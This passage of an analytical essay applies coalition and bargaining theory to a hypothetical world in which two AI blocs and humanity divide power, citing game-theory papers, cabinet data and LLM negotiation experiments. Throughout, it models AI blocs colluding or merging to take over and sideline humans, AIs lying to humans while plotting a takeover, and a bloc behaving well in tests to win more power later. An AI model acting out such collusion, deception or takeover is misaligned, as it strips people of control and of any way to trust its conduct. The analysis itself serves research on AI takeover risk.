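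He then extends the idea to games with any number of players. Each player has a minimum payoff that the others can't push it below. Any outcome that gives every player at least that minimum can be a program equilibrium, because the programs can include instructions to punish any player who submits a different program.

The theorem covers a very wide range of agreements. The blocs could use such programs to divide everything between themselves and leave humans the bare minimum, or all three parties could use them to guarantee humans a third. Tennenholtz considers only one player changing its program at a time. A and B could rewrite theirs together, so a treaty among all three would still be vulnerable to the joint betrayal that coalition theory is about.

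Requiring identical programs is also fragile, since a single extra space makes both sides defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Two such programs always cooperate with each other, because each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on, until one simulated copy cooperates unconditionally and the rest follow. If the probability is 5 per cent, this takes about twenty steps on average. Against an opponent that always defects, the program then cooperates only one time in twenty, so the opponent gains very little by cheating it.

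Another approach is to write programs that cooperate whenever they can prove that the other program will too. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* drops Tennenholtz's restriction to programs without loops and reduces players' payoffs the longer their programs run. These studies suggest that cooperation depends less on one particular program, but they all assume that the players can see the code.

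Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a lot about cooperation between AIs, made the broader claim in 2019 that AIs would probably coordinate much more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by merging. Two AIs with different goals could create a successor that pursued both goals to an agreed degree, and hand everything over to it. After merging, neither would have a promise left to break. If A and B did this in the 49–49–2 world, their successor would have 98 units and the humans would be a null player.

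### Whether the code shown is the code that acts

A modern AI system is a neural network, which consists mostly of numbers set by training. A bloc could hand over all those numbers without revealing much about what it intends to do. Goldstein calls AI systems "famously uninterpretable" because nobody writes their plans into them, and adds that they can behave differently in situations unlike those they were tested in. AIs might become much better than humans at interpreting such networks, but the networks would also be more complicated and would belong to rivals with strong reasons to hide something.

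Tennenholtz's program only compares two texts, so it doesn't have to understand its opponent. This helps exact copies of the same AI, but two blocs with different goals are not copies. They could still use the idea by writing a short treaty program together and giving it control of their weapons or computers. Each bloc would then need to understand only the treaty program, not the other bloc's mind.

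Humans, like AIs, could read a short treaty program. Yudkowsky's argument that humans would be left out therefore requires both that binding programs are possible and that the blocs depend on programs only AIs can understand. If simple programs were enough, humans might join on the same terms, provided they had something worth putting under a program's control.

A bloc could also show one program and run another. Tennenholtz avoids this by having all the programs run on a shared computer, and he assumes that the players then carry out the actions the programs choose. Two hostile blocs would have to build such a computer, and each would suspect the other of tampering with the chips. Even a computer that nobody had tampered with could control only what the blocs had connected to it, so the treaty would not cover a fleet of drones that B had kept secret.

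A merger has the same weakness at the moment of handover. The blocs could build the successor together, each watching every step, but each would still need to know that the other had given up everything it owned. The blocs have weights of 49 each, so keeping back a few units could decide who won if the merger failed.

The AIs' advantage over humans is plausible but unproven. It needn't be large to matter, since a bloc choosing between two partners only has to trust one more than the other.

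### How missing links change the power of each player

The power indices assume that any two players can form an alliance. The economist Roger Myerson, in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977), developed a way to calculate what happens when some can't. He drew the players as points and joined those who could cooperate directly. In a voting game, a coalition then wins only if it contains a group with enough votes whose members are all connected, directly or through other members of the group (Feinberg, *An Incomplete Cooperation Structure for a Voting Game Can Be Strategically Stable*, 1998). The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this restricted game.

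Two players are linked here if they can make promises that both believe. With weights of 49, 49 and 2, the method gives the following results.

| Pairs that can make deals | A | B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A with B, A with humans | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A with B only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A with humans only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A with humans, B with humans | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

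If only A trusts the humans, B and the humans still have a majority of 51 units, but they can't form a coalition without A. A therefore belongs to every winning coalition, as it did when it had 50 units. If neither bloc trusts the humans, their score is zero, as if they had no weight. The last row shows the opposite case, where the blocs trust humans but not each other, and humans have two thirds of the power despite having a fiftieth of the weight.

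This suggests that humans could gain from being an honest go-between. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* calculates another index, which gives credit to each link and divides it between the two players the link joins. If all six countries can talk to each other, Luxembourg scores 0.10 on this index, even under the rule that made it a null player, because an agreement might be reached through a conversation it took part in. However, such a score is a poor guide to what Luxembourg could demand, since the others could always talk without it.

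A bloc may also refuse a link with humans whom it trusts. *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions* (Aumann and Myerson, 1988) gives an example in which any two of three players can earn 60 together and all three can earn 72. If two of them meet first, they take 30 each and leave the third out. Inviting the third player would increase the total, but each would then expect only 24. They wouldn't risk offering the newcomer just 4 either, because they couldn't predict the outcome once all three were negotiating.

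The same reasoning applies to blocs A and B. Suppose they are linked to each other and the humans have no links, so A's score is one half. A could raise its score to two thirds by also linking with the humans. But B and the humans would then both gain by linking with each other, which would reduce A's score to one third. If A thinks two steps ahead, it leaves the humans out. If A and the humans had linked first, they would have had the same reason to leave out B.

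Who reaches an agreement first could therefore matter a great deal. Blocs that negotiate in milliseconds have an advantage, but people work with AI systems long before any blocs exist, so the first links might well be with humans. In this model, players can't break a link once they have made it, though real partners can.

*On the Stability of Cooperation Structures* considers players who each choose their own links, and finds that a network joining everybody is stable in a very large class of games. In the 49–49–2 world, if one bloc alone cut its link with the humans, its share would fall from a third to a sixth. If both blocs cut their links together, each bloc's share would rise to a half. So humans who already have working agreements with both blocs are fairly safe from either bloc acting alone, but much less safe if the two act together.

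Feinberg gives a more complicated example of such refusals, in which some pairs of parties in an eight-party parliament stay unlinked even though a link would immediately benefit both. At least one party in each pair refuses because it foresees that the link would lead to others and eventually leave it weaker.

### The price of doubt

A link is either present or absent, but trust usually comes in degrees. The simple calculation below illustrates this for the 49–49–2 world and does not come from any published study. Let q be the probability that bloc B keeps its promises and p the probability that the humans keep theirs. Bloc A must choose either bloc B or the humans as its partner, and it gets nothing if that partner cheats.

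If B offers an even split, A can expect q/2. If the humans want to keep a share h of the prize, A can expect p(1 − h) from them. A therefore prefers the humans as long as they ask for less than this:

**Largest share humans can take = 1 − q/(2p)**

But B might not insist on half. An alliance between A and the humans would leave B with nothing, so B has reason to keep raising its offer until A gets almost the whole prize. A can then expect up to q from B. The humans can offer at most the whole prize, which is worth p to A, so B can outbid them whenever p is below q. If p is higher than q, the humans can outbid B and still keep up to 1 − q/p of the prize.

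| Humans keep promises (p) | B keeps promises (q) | Humans' largest share if B offers half | Humans' largest share if B bids freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 50 per cent | almost nothing |
| 90 per cent | 99 per cent | 45 per cent | A chooses B |
| 60 per cent | 90 per cent | 25 per cent | A chooses B |
| 40 per cent | 90 per cent | A chooses B | A chooses B |
| 90 per cent | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 33 per cent |

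If B offers A only half the prize, the humans can make up for a good deal of doubt about their promises by asking for less, but if B bids freely, even a small difference in reliability decides which offer is better for A. Suppose the humans keep their promises with probability p of 90 per cent, and B with probability q of 99 per cent. B can then keep 9 per cent of the prize and still make A a better offer than the humans can, even if they offer A all of it.

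The probability p that humans keep a promise is likely to be lower because they are many people. If a promise needs ten governments to keep their word, and each does so independently with a probability of 95 per cent, the chance that all of them do is only 60 per cent. The promise might also have to survive elections and depend on officials who never agreed to it. A bloc that acts as one player avoids most of these problems, although its goals could still change if it replaced its systems with newer ones.

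The humans' weakness can help them. If A and B share a victory, B still has 49 units and can try to destroy A, whereas humans with 2 units could do much less harm. Suppose that if B cheated, A would lose its share and also suffer harm equal to the value of the whole prize. If q is 90 per cent, an even split with B is then worth only 0.35 to A (0.45 minus 0.10). Humans with a p of 60 per cent could ask for 42 per cent of the prize, up from 25 per cent.

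That advantage applies only after the fighting. If the humans change sides during it, B has 51 units and A loses. A would prefer the humans to transfer their 2 units at the start, so that it doesn't have to rely on a promise. The humans would then have nothing left to withhold if A refused to keep its side of the deal.

### Courts and conspirators

Tom Davidson believes humans can make more credible promises to AIs than AIs can make to each other, because humans could back their offers with the law. AIs planning a takeover would be breaking the law and lying to humans, which should make them doubt each other. Davidson compares them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after undermining the rule of law, and notes that some countries have disproportionately many coups.

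A contract makes a promise believable by penalizing whoever breaks it. If a company owes an AI money and refuses to pay, a court can take the money from the company's account. AIs would need the right to own property and to sue for this to work. Goldstein suggests giving them property and contract rights, mainly because trade would then give humans and AIs more to lose from a war. Reputation also discourages broken promises, since a government that cheats one AI will find it harder to recruit the next. Humans could also appoint an AI delegate to negotiate and carry out their agreements, if they could trust the delegate.

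Courts are good at enforcing promises made by people and companies, but a legislature can repeal the law that a contract depends on. Lukas Finnveden, who argued the other side in the discussion with Davidson, noted that a few individuals would struggle to give AIs legal rights that the rest of humanity was unlikely to take away. He thought an AI with modest wants might be satisfied with a large amount of Bitcoin. This would work because the AI would be paid in advance and would not have to rely on a promise.

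Courts today also depend on the police and, in the last resort, the army to enforce their judgments. If AI blocs held 98 of the 100 units, a human court could rule against bloc A, but only bloc B would be strong enough to enforce the ruling. Davidson's argument is therefore much stronger for a period when humans still run most institutions than for the 49–49–2 world.

Finnveden didn't expect AIs to rely on one another's word. He thought they would try to ensure that each still had some bargaining power after a takeover. Two blocs with 49 units each already have this power, and they would keep it if they split the humans' 2 units evenly, so they need to trust each other only during the split. Davidson replied that humans could try to arrange the same kind of balance with an AI, but accepted that AIs might be more willing to do it.

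Finnveden thought there was less than a 50% chance that humans would make a credible offer of a large share of future resources, even if such an offer would be enough to prevent a takeover. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, while humans might not.

### Whether humans could rely on the bloc

Humans would have at least as much reason to doubt a bloc's promise. Suppose A promises them a third of everything in return for their help. Together they defeat B, and A takes B's 49 units. A now has 98 units and the humans have 2, so the humans will get their third only if A still wants to give it. This is an extreme form of Fearon's problem of the growing power, because the alliance itself causes the growth.

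Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes reassure the others by giving up part of its new strength. In the balance-of-power politics of earlier centuries, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. For humans to be sure that A couldn't overrule them, A would have to stop at 50 units, so it could take only one of B's 49. The other 48 would have to go to the humans or stay with B. An alliance that was safe for the humans would therefore offer A very little, and a bloc would hardly go to war for one unit.

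Dividing the deal into small steps doesn't solve this if there is an exact quota. Two parties who distrust each other can normally exchange a little at a time, so that neither risks much at any point. But the step that takes A from 50 units to 51 gives it control of everything, however small the step is. Fearon makes a similar point about land in a footnote, saying that states would fight over strategic territory only if even the smallest possible transfer greatly changed a state's chances of victory.

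The humans would be safer if strength affected the outcome of a war more gradually. Suppose A has 80 units after the victory and the humans have 20, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total. By attacking, A would have an 80 per cent chance of ending up with all 100 units, which is worth 80 units on average. A already has 80, so any loss from fighting would make peace the better choice. If the odds of winning instead equal the cube of the ratio of the two sides' strengths, A wins more than 98 per cent of the time and gains about 18 units on average. It would then keep its promise only if it expected to lose more than that in the fighting.

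Goldstein warns that this reasoning fails when one side is vastly stronger, because it would lose almost nothing by crushing the other. He also doubts that humans and AIs could easily agree on limits once a war had started. Human enemies often hold back because each can retaliate in kind, for example by bombing a city after losing one. AIs might have no cities or civilians, so humans could not retaliate in kind if a bloc broke its word.

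## How current AI agents bargain and form coalitions

Most of the evidence on how partners divide their gains comes from politicians and students, but researchers have also begun to put AI agents into similar games. An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. Most of the recent experiments use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers give the agent its goal in a written instruction, called a prompt, and the goal usually lasts only as long as the game.

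### Agents that learned by playing

An older experiment used no language. At the AI company DeepMind, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out moves and gradually favours those that earn more reward. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduces the problem of team formation with the example of a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2.

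Their own games had five agents with weights of around 6, and a team needed a combined weight of 15 to win a fixed reward. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepted, the game ended. If anyone refused, either a new round began or the game ended and nobody got anything. After 500,000 practice games, the researchers compared each agent's average winnings with its Shapley value, the measure behind the Shapley–Shubik index.

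In most games, the agents' earnings were close to their Shapley values. When power was very unequal, the strong agents still earned more than the weak ones, but the gap was smaller than the gap between their Shapley values. To test whether the agents had misjudged their own strength, the researchers repeated the training and showed them everyone's Shapley value, but the pattern stayed the same.

This suggests that agents can learn, without knowing any theory, that being needed benefits them. But an agent of average weight could win with any two others of average weight, and no agent was nearly as small as a player with 2 units facing two players with 49 each.

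The researchers also replaced one learning agent with a program that divided rewards in proportion to weight, much as Gamson's law predicts. It earned 17.8 per cent of the reward on average, against 20.3 per cent for a learning agent in the same position. Another program, which used Shapley values, earned 18.5 per cent. Both programs picked their teams at random and rejected half of the offers that exactly matched the share their formula gave them, so their poor results are only weak evidence against proportional division.

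In another version, the agents moved around a grid and had to meet in the same area to form a team. The heaviest agent's share fell sharply when it started far from these areas, because the others had time to agree without it. Fast-moving AI blocs might similarly reach agreements without humans.

### Voting with and without a veto

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested how the voting rule affects a weaker party. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. After a round of offers and counteroffers, one representative chose a final plan from a list of eight, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

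In 12 of the games the groups' interests conflicted, and only one plan would have left all three better off than the fallback. Each of these games ran twice under each voting rule, once with each of two versions of the messages between representatives, which gave 24 final votes per rule.

| Votes needed | Plans put to a vote | Plans passed | Passed plans that left one group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
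| Two of three | 24 | 15 | 15 |
| All three | 24 | 2 | 0 |

Under majority rule, two groups repeatedly gained at the expense of the third, as expected from coalition theory. Unanimity protected everyone from such losses, but the agents almost never found the plan that would have helped all three groups. The two representatives who made counteroffers never suggested it in 24 attempts.

Ali then ran 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each game required unanimity, and two of the four plans would have helped every group. The representative that stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could first ask for a different one, and in all 60 games it asked for a plan that helped every group.

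The proposer usually ignored the request. In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan that would give them 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer offered one that would give them 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, and everyone received the fallback.

Across the 60 games, the proposer offered a plan that helped everyone only 6 times. In a parallel run of the same games, the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit and made such an offer 31 times, about as often as if it had picked plans at random. All 37 of these offers passed, and the threatened representative vetoed the rest.

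So a veto can protect humans without gaining them anything if their partners fail to work out what humans would accept. The protection also depends on what humans keep when talks fail. The second group kept its 42 points because the rules guaranteed them. If two AI blocs could take the humans' resources whenever talks failed, the humans would gain little by voting no.

### How stable the groups were

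A coalition also has to last, and *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested this with six agents that sorted themselves into teams to answer questions requiring mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents used GPT-4, two used Claude 3 Opus and two used Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. One agent could change teams in each round. The result counted as stable if no agent chose to move, and unstable if some agent still did after 30 rounds.

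With a plain prompt, 41.8 per cent of 400 trials ended in a stable arrangement. This rose to 58.4 per cent with a prompt to reason step by step, and to 73.2 per cent with a prompt to also compare the teams' skills and the costs of working together. The experiment had 2,400 trials in total, including those for three other methods of forming teams.

Guo and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to consistency. Agents with the plain prompt gave the same answer to a repeated question 64 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for those with the most detailed prompt. In one unstable trial, an agent kept joining and leaving the same team, which would make it hard to rely on as an ally even if it didn't intend to cheat.

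These figures are weak evidence of how well the teams suited their members. The researchers scored a team by averaging its best member's score in each skill and subtracting a penalty that rose with the team's size, and the members shared the result equally. By that formula, every agent would have done best alone. The strongest GPT-4 agent scores 0.57 by itself, while no team of two or more gives its members as much as 0.20 each. The 73.2 per cent figure measures how often agents stopped wanting to move, whether or not they had good reason to stay.

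The stability test was also weak for a world of rival blocs, because it covered only one agent leaving at a time, not two blocs jointly dropping the humans.

### How the model and the prompt affect the split

Unlike the agents in the team experiment, those in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) had a prize to bargain over. Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each of 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a price. Only the buyer knew how much demand there was, and neither side earned anything without a deal.

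In the main experiment, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time. How they split the profit depended heavily on which company made the model. Buyers received an average of 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Among Alibaba's models, the buyer's share ranged from 53 to 91 per cent.

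A more capable model had an advantage over a weaker one from the same company. A buyer using GPT-5.2 got 37.9 per cent of the profit against a seller using the same model, while a buyer using the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent against that seller. Capability did not reliably predict results between models from different companies. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27 per cent of the profit when it sold to the top models of the other two companies.

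The prompt mattered even more. Both agents learned from it how quickly each side's profit would shrink if they took longer to agree. Differences in these rates accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's design could explain in how the agents split the profit.

Patience is similarly important in bargaining theory. Suppose a buyer makes the first offer in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, and each round of delay cuts the value of the buyer's profit by 10 per cent and the seller's by 60 per cent. The buyer should then get about 94 per cent of the gains. If the two rates are swapped, the buyer should get only 16 per cent.

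Patience and a model's bargaining style could both change what humans receive from a bloc, but power indices and seat counts leave them out. Humans could instruct an AI negotiator to be patient, as a company might. But a bloc could do the same, and real delay might still hurt the humans more than the bloc. The experiment also had only two parties, so neither could threaten to deal with someone else, as a kingmaker can.

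### Whether agents prefer other AIs

We found no experiment in which AI agents choose between a human and another AI as a coalition partner, though one may exist. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) uses language models to represent Belgian parties in talks to form a government, but it steers each model to follow its party's positions. The talks are therefore better evidence about Belgian politics than about whom an AI would choose for itself.

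The closest evidence comes from a study of trust, Bo (2026), *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, which tested eight models. When asked directly, the models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they saw how a human and an algorithm had performed and had to bet on one, they disproportionately chose the algorithm, even when it had clearly done worse. An AI bloc that described humans as more trustworthy might therefore still choose another AI as a partner.

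A second experiment suggests the opposite. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) split 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between members. The agents favoured their own group when everyone was an AI, but not when the researchers told them the other group was entirely human.

In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested whether models favour work made by AI. They asked models to choose between two products or two scientific papers. Both options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a model, and the models were not told which was which. The 2025 journal version added films and used five models both to write the descriptions and to choose between them.

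For products, the five models chose GPT-4's description over the human one between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 per cent of the time. The results for papers are harder to interpret because, in the 2024 version, the human judges also preferred GPT-4's summaries, by 167 choices to 88. The models may simply have recognised better writing. The judges were a small group of research assistants.

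This bias appears to be a shared liking for text written by any model. If each model favoured only its own writing, the bias would give rival blocs no reason to prefer each other to humans. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices from the later version and found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than each writer's general appeal and each chooser's habits would predict. The margin of error ran from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true figure could be zero. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points.

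If models share a liking for AI-written text, that is worse for humans, since a bloc might find a rival bloc's proposals more persuasive than human ones. Humans may be able to fix this simply by having a model write their proposals. The models in these tests responded to the style of a text without knowing who had written it. But a bloc choosing an ally would know who was making the offer and would have much more at stake than a model choosing a product.

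### Stronger systems with lasting goals

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many agents in one evaluation had coordinated without anyone telling them to. This makes spontaneous cooperation among AIs more plausible, but instances run by one developer are not rival blocs. They may have similar training and the same task, and may have nothing to divide. Ali's games have a similar limitation, because a single model played all three representatives.

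Some of the agents' mistakes will probably disappear as models improve. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the weakest models accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the most capable models. A stronger proposer would probably also account for the fact that a plan needs all three votes. That would help humans who had a veto, but the same proposer would more quickly identify when it could win without them.

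Differences in bargaining style may last longer, since they were large even among the most capable models. Blocs that grew out of different companies' systems might therefore treat a small partner differently, even if they had equal weight and calculated equally well.

Extrapolating to systems with lasting goals is much harder. An agent in these experiments has no reason to accept a bad deal today in order to be stronger in a year. A bloc might have one, and might also behave well in tests because it expected people to give it more power afterwards. Winners in these games also could not take a partner's weight or refuse to pay what they had promised.

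Researchers could test some of this with today's models. They could give 49 votes each to agents from two companies and 2 votes to a third player. In some games they would tell the agents that the third player was human, and in others that it was an AI. The winners could then choose whether to pay their partner, and would carry their winnings into the next game. This would show whether the label changes whom the agents choose and whether they keep their promises. It could not show what a system would do if it cared about the outcome after the experiment ended.

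## Whether winners keep partners they do not need

If there are three equal blocs and humans have 2 per cent of the weight, any two blocs have a majority without them. Humans could still be on the winning side, but only as a surplus partner. The best-known theory of coalition size predicts that winners will leave such partners out, yet real governments often keep them.

### Riker's size principle

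In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the American political scientist William Riker argued that in certain conflicts people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger" (quoted in Damiani, 2026, *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*). This became known as the size principle.

The principle applies to zero-sum games, where the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. Suppose 101 players stake one unit each and the winners divide the losers' stakes. A coalition of 51 takes 50 units, or about 0.98 for each member. Each additional member leaves less to divide among more winners, so a coalition of 76 takes only 25 units, or about a third of a unit each. If all 101 players join, there are no losers' stakes to divide.

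Riker also assumed that players are rational, have perfect information, and can attract a partner by promising it part of the winnings (a side payment).

In the 49–49–2 world, the principle favours humans. An alliance of the two blocs would hold 98 units and could take only the humans' 2, while a bloc allied with the humans would hold 51 and could take its rival's 49. With three equal blocs, the principle works against humans, because two allied blocs can take 34.7 units if they exclude the humans but only 32.7 if they let the humans keep what they have.

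The fixed prize is the easiest assumption to question. Martin Shubik, who reviewed the manuscript for Yale University Press, thought Riker relied too heavily on this assumption and that the indefinite length of political dealings mattered more. If cooperation makes the prize grow, an extra partner may add more to it than it takes as its share.

Theorists also disputed whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* (Shepsle 1974) defended the principle against Robert Butterworth's criticism by examining five-player games. The debate produced a narrower version of the principle, in which only minimum winning coalitions form if the excluded players gain nothing by joining forces. An excluded bloc and excluded humans might gain a good deal by joining forces, so the winners could have a reason to bring the humans in.

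Riker himself expected larger coalitions when information is poor. In his example, two groups have 48 loyal members each, five players are uncommitted, and 51 votes win. Each group needs three of the five but doesn't know what they will do, so Riker argued that it should make offers to four or all five. If, for illustration, each player independently has a three-quarters chance of accepting, a group gets the three it needs 42 per cent of the time with three offers and 90 per cent of the time with five. Damiani objects that Riker never explains why a group wouldn't make better offers to just three players.

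This exception makes the principle hard to test, because a defender can blame any oversized coalition on uncertainty. Riker therefore looked at what leaders do when they must know their coalition is too large. After the War of 1812, the American Federalist party nearly disappeared, and almost every politician belonged to the Democratic-Republicans. By Riker's account, the coalition Andrew Jackson took over in 1829 was worth little because nearly everybody claimed to be in it, and he drove some members out. Riker chose this example and a few similar ones himself, so they illustrate the principle more than they test it.

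### How often governments have surplus members

Cabinets provide a broader test. *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe* (Improta, 2023) classified 698 of them in 20 countries between 1945 and 2021.

| Type of cabinet | Share |
|---|---|
| Coalition with surplus parties | 31 per cent |
| Minimal winning coalition | 28.5 per cent |
| One party with a majority | 16.5 per cent |
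| One party without a majority | 13.4 per cent |
| Several parties without a majority | 10.5 per cent |

Slightly more than half of majority coalitions had at least one party they didn't need. The share varied greatly between countries. Minimal winning coalitions made up almost 80 per cent of cabinets in Austria and Germany, but Switzerland never had one. Tuttnauer's *Supersize me* describes surplus coalitions as the norm in Finland, Switzerland and Israel.

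These figures are a serious problem for the size principle as a general law of politics. They are less informative about AI blocs, because parties have reasons to share power that blocs may lack. A party may care more about policy than about ministries, in which case it loses little by including a surplus partner with similar views. Parties may also want to share the blame for unpopular decisions. Improta found that surplus coalitions outnumbered minimal winning ones by a wider margin in periods of economic trouble, which would fit that explanation. AI blocs without voters would not have this reason to share power.

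The minority cabinets, almost a quarter of the total, survived with support from parties outside the government. Humans might likewise get concessions from a ruling coalition without belonging to it, but only if the coalition sometimes needed their support.

### Insurance against defection

A coalition with no weight to spare loses if a single member leaves. Suppose 51 of 101 players form a coalition and each member has a 2 per cent chance of defecting, independently of the others. The chance that all 51 stay is 36 per cent. With four extra members, the coalition can survive up to four defections, and its chance of keeping a majority rises above 99 per cent.

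Humans can provide this insurance only if their weight can replace a defector's. In the 49–49–2 world it can, so humans who reliably sided with whichever bloc kept the agreement would deter both blocs from breaking it. With three equal blocs, humans could not provide this insurance.

The same idea applies to bargains that take a long time to carry out. In *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, Carrubba and Volden (2000) modelled legislators who trade votes for one another's bills. They found that coalitions of any size, from a bare majority to the whole legislature, can form, depending on the conditions.

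An example shows how a surplus partner can help. Five parties each have a favourite bill, which is worth 6 to its sponsor but reduces every party's payoff by 1, including the sponsor's. If three parties pass one another's bills, each gains 3. But once the first party's bill has passed, that party can avoid losing 1 by voting against the second bill, which then fails. The others foresee this and refuse the deal.

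With a fourth party in the deal, the second bill passes even if the first party votes against it, so that party gains nothing by cheating. Each member now gains only 2, because it has to pay for four bills, but the bargain holds as long as no two members cheat together.

Evidence from real governments supports this explanation. In *The Formation of Oversized Coalitions in Parliamentary Democracies*, Volden and Carrubba (2004) tested five theories together, using data from 24 countries between 1955 and 1998. On balance, the evidence suggested that surplus coalitions form when bargains are harder to maintain. They found mixed support for the theory that surplus coalitions form when the largest party is relatively small and extreme, and none for the theory that they form when existing policy is extreme. Coalitions of ideological neighbours may also contain a surplus party, but they seemed to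 form for different reasons than the original theory gave.

If surplus partners are useful because promises are unreliable, blocs that can bind themselves with treaty programs or a merger have less use for them, including humans. Humans would be most useful to blocs that wanted a long series of agreements but couldn't fully trust each other.

### Partners needed under another rule

Some partners that seem unnecessary are needed for votes an observer has overlooked. A government with a majority in one chamber may need another party to pass its bills in the second chamber, or to reach the two-thirds majority that a constitutional change often requires.

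The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Volden and Carrubba found no support for the idea that parties form surplus coalitions to secure a majority in the upper house. But *Oversized Government Coalitions in Latin America* reports that in Brazil between 1989 and 2010, both supermajority rules and the dynamics of a two-chamber congress made surplus coalitions more common. Party discipline and the president's approval ratings had no such effect. The findings may differ because the systems of government do, since a Brazilian president doesn't need a majority in congress to stay in office.

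A two-thirds quota or a separate ownership requirement could likewise make a human partner that seems surplus to a coalition of AI blocs pivotal, for as long as the blocs kept to the rule.

### Nine votes can cost less than five

A large coalition can also be cheaper than a small one. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder showed this in *Buying Supermajorities* (1996) with a model of two rivals who pay legislators for their votes. The leader makes its offers first. Its rival sees them and can respond, but will spend at most W in total.

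Suppose nine voters don't care which side wins and take the better offer, and the rival will pay up to W in total to win. If the leader buys five votes, the rival gets the other four for almost nothing and needs only one more. It can spend nearly all of W on that vote, so the leader has to pay each of its five voters W, or 5W in total. If the leader buys all nine votes, the rival has to win back five. It can offer each of the five only W/5, so the leader can keep all nine for W/5 each, or 1.8W in total.

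| Votes the leader buys | Votes the rival must win back | Payment per voter | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | W | 5W |
| 6 | 2 | W/2 | 3W |
| 7 | 3 | W/3 | 2.33W |
| 8 | 4 | W/4 | 2W |
| 9 | 5 | W/5 | 1.8W |

This reverses Riker's reasoning. Every partner still has to be paid, but an extra one makes all the others cheaper to keep.

Suppose the nine voters are eight AI blocs with 12.25 units of weight each and the humans with 2. Any five of the nine have a majority, so the humans' vote counts as much as any other. A leader that buys all eight blocs but not the humans pays 2W, and one that also buys the humans pays only 1.8W in total. If there were nine equal AI blocs plus the humans, the humans would be a null player, so the leader would save nothing by including them.

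Even where humans are worth recruiting, a bloc need not offer them much. A voter in the coalition of nine receives only a fifth of what a voter in the coalition of five would get. The model also requires a rival with time to make a counter-offer. A bloc that could win before its rivals responded would have much less reason to recruit extra supporters.

### The price of extra strength

A coalition at war may have no surplus partners, because any extra strength makes victory somewhat more likely. When two of three equal blocs fight the third and the odds equal the ratio of strengths, the humans' 2 units shift the result by two percentage points. A rough calculation, which doesn't come from any published study, estimates what this shift is worth, assuming that the winning side takes everything and the fighting destroys nothing.

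If the humans would otherwise fight for the third bloc, the two allies should be willing to give the humans up to about 3 of the 100 units after a victory. If the humans would otherwise stay neutral, their help is worth only about 1 unit. Both figures hardly change if the odds follow the cube of the ratio.

The humans could bargain for a little more than they already have, but only by credibly threatening to join the other side. If they stayed neutral, they would have to accept less than their own 2 units. The allies would also need a reason to keep the bargain after the war, and Riker expected winning coalitions to drop members after a total victory.

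### Autocrats who share posts

Autocracies are in some ways a closer parallel than parliaments, because a ruler who excludes a group doesn't have to face it at the next election. In *How Is Power Shared in Africa?* (2015), Patrick Francois, Ilia Rainer and Francesco Trebbi examined the ethnicity of cabinet ministers in fifteen African countries since independence. Most of these governments were autocracies. The ruling coalitions were large rather than limited to the ruler's own ethnic group and a few allies, and ethnic groups held posts roughly in proportion to their populations. The pattern also held for the most powerful ministries.

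Francois and his colleagues explain this by the ruler's need to balance two dangers. Groups outside the government may start a revolution, and ministers inside it may attempt a coup. Bringing in another group leaves fewer people outside who might revolt, but puts more people in a position to seize power.

Humans' ability to cause damage could matter more than their ability to complete a majority. Suppose excluded humans would have a 5 per cent chance of destroying half of everything the winners owned. The winners' expected loss would be 2.5 per cent, so they would gain by giving the humans 2 per cent if this kept them peaceful. Humans inside the coalition would also be too weak to take it over by themselves.

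However, a bloc that could disarm humans for less than 2 per cent would have no reason to give them that much. The threat humans pose might even encourage the bloc to disarm them early. A ministry is also a weak guarantee, since a ruler can dismiss a minister once the danger of revolt has passed. African rulers have often shared posts with groups they might have excluded, but that is no reason to expect sharing with people who can neither revolt nor help.

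### Whether AIs would protect human property to protect their own

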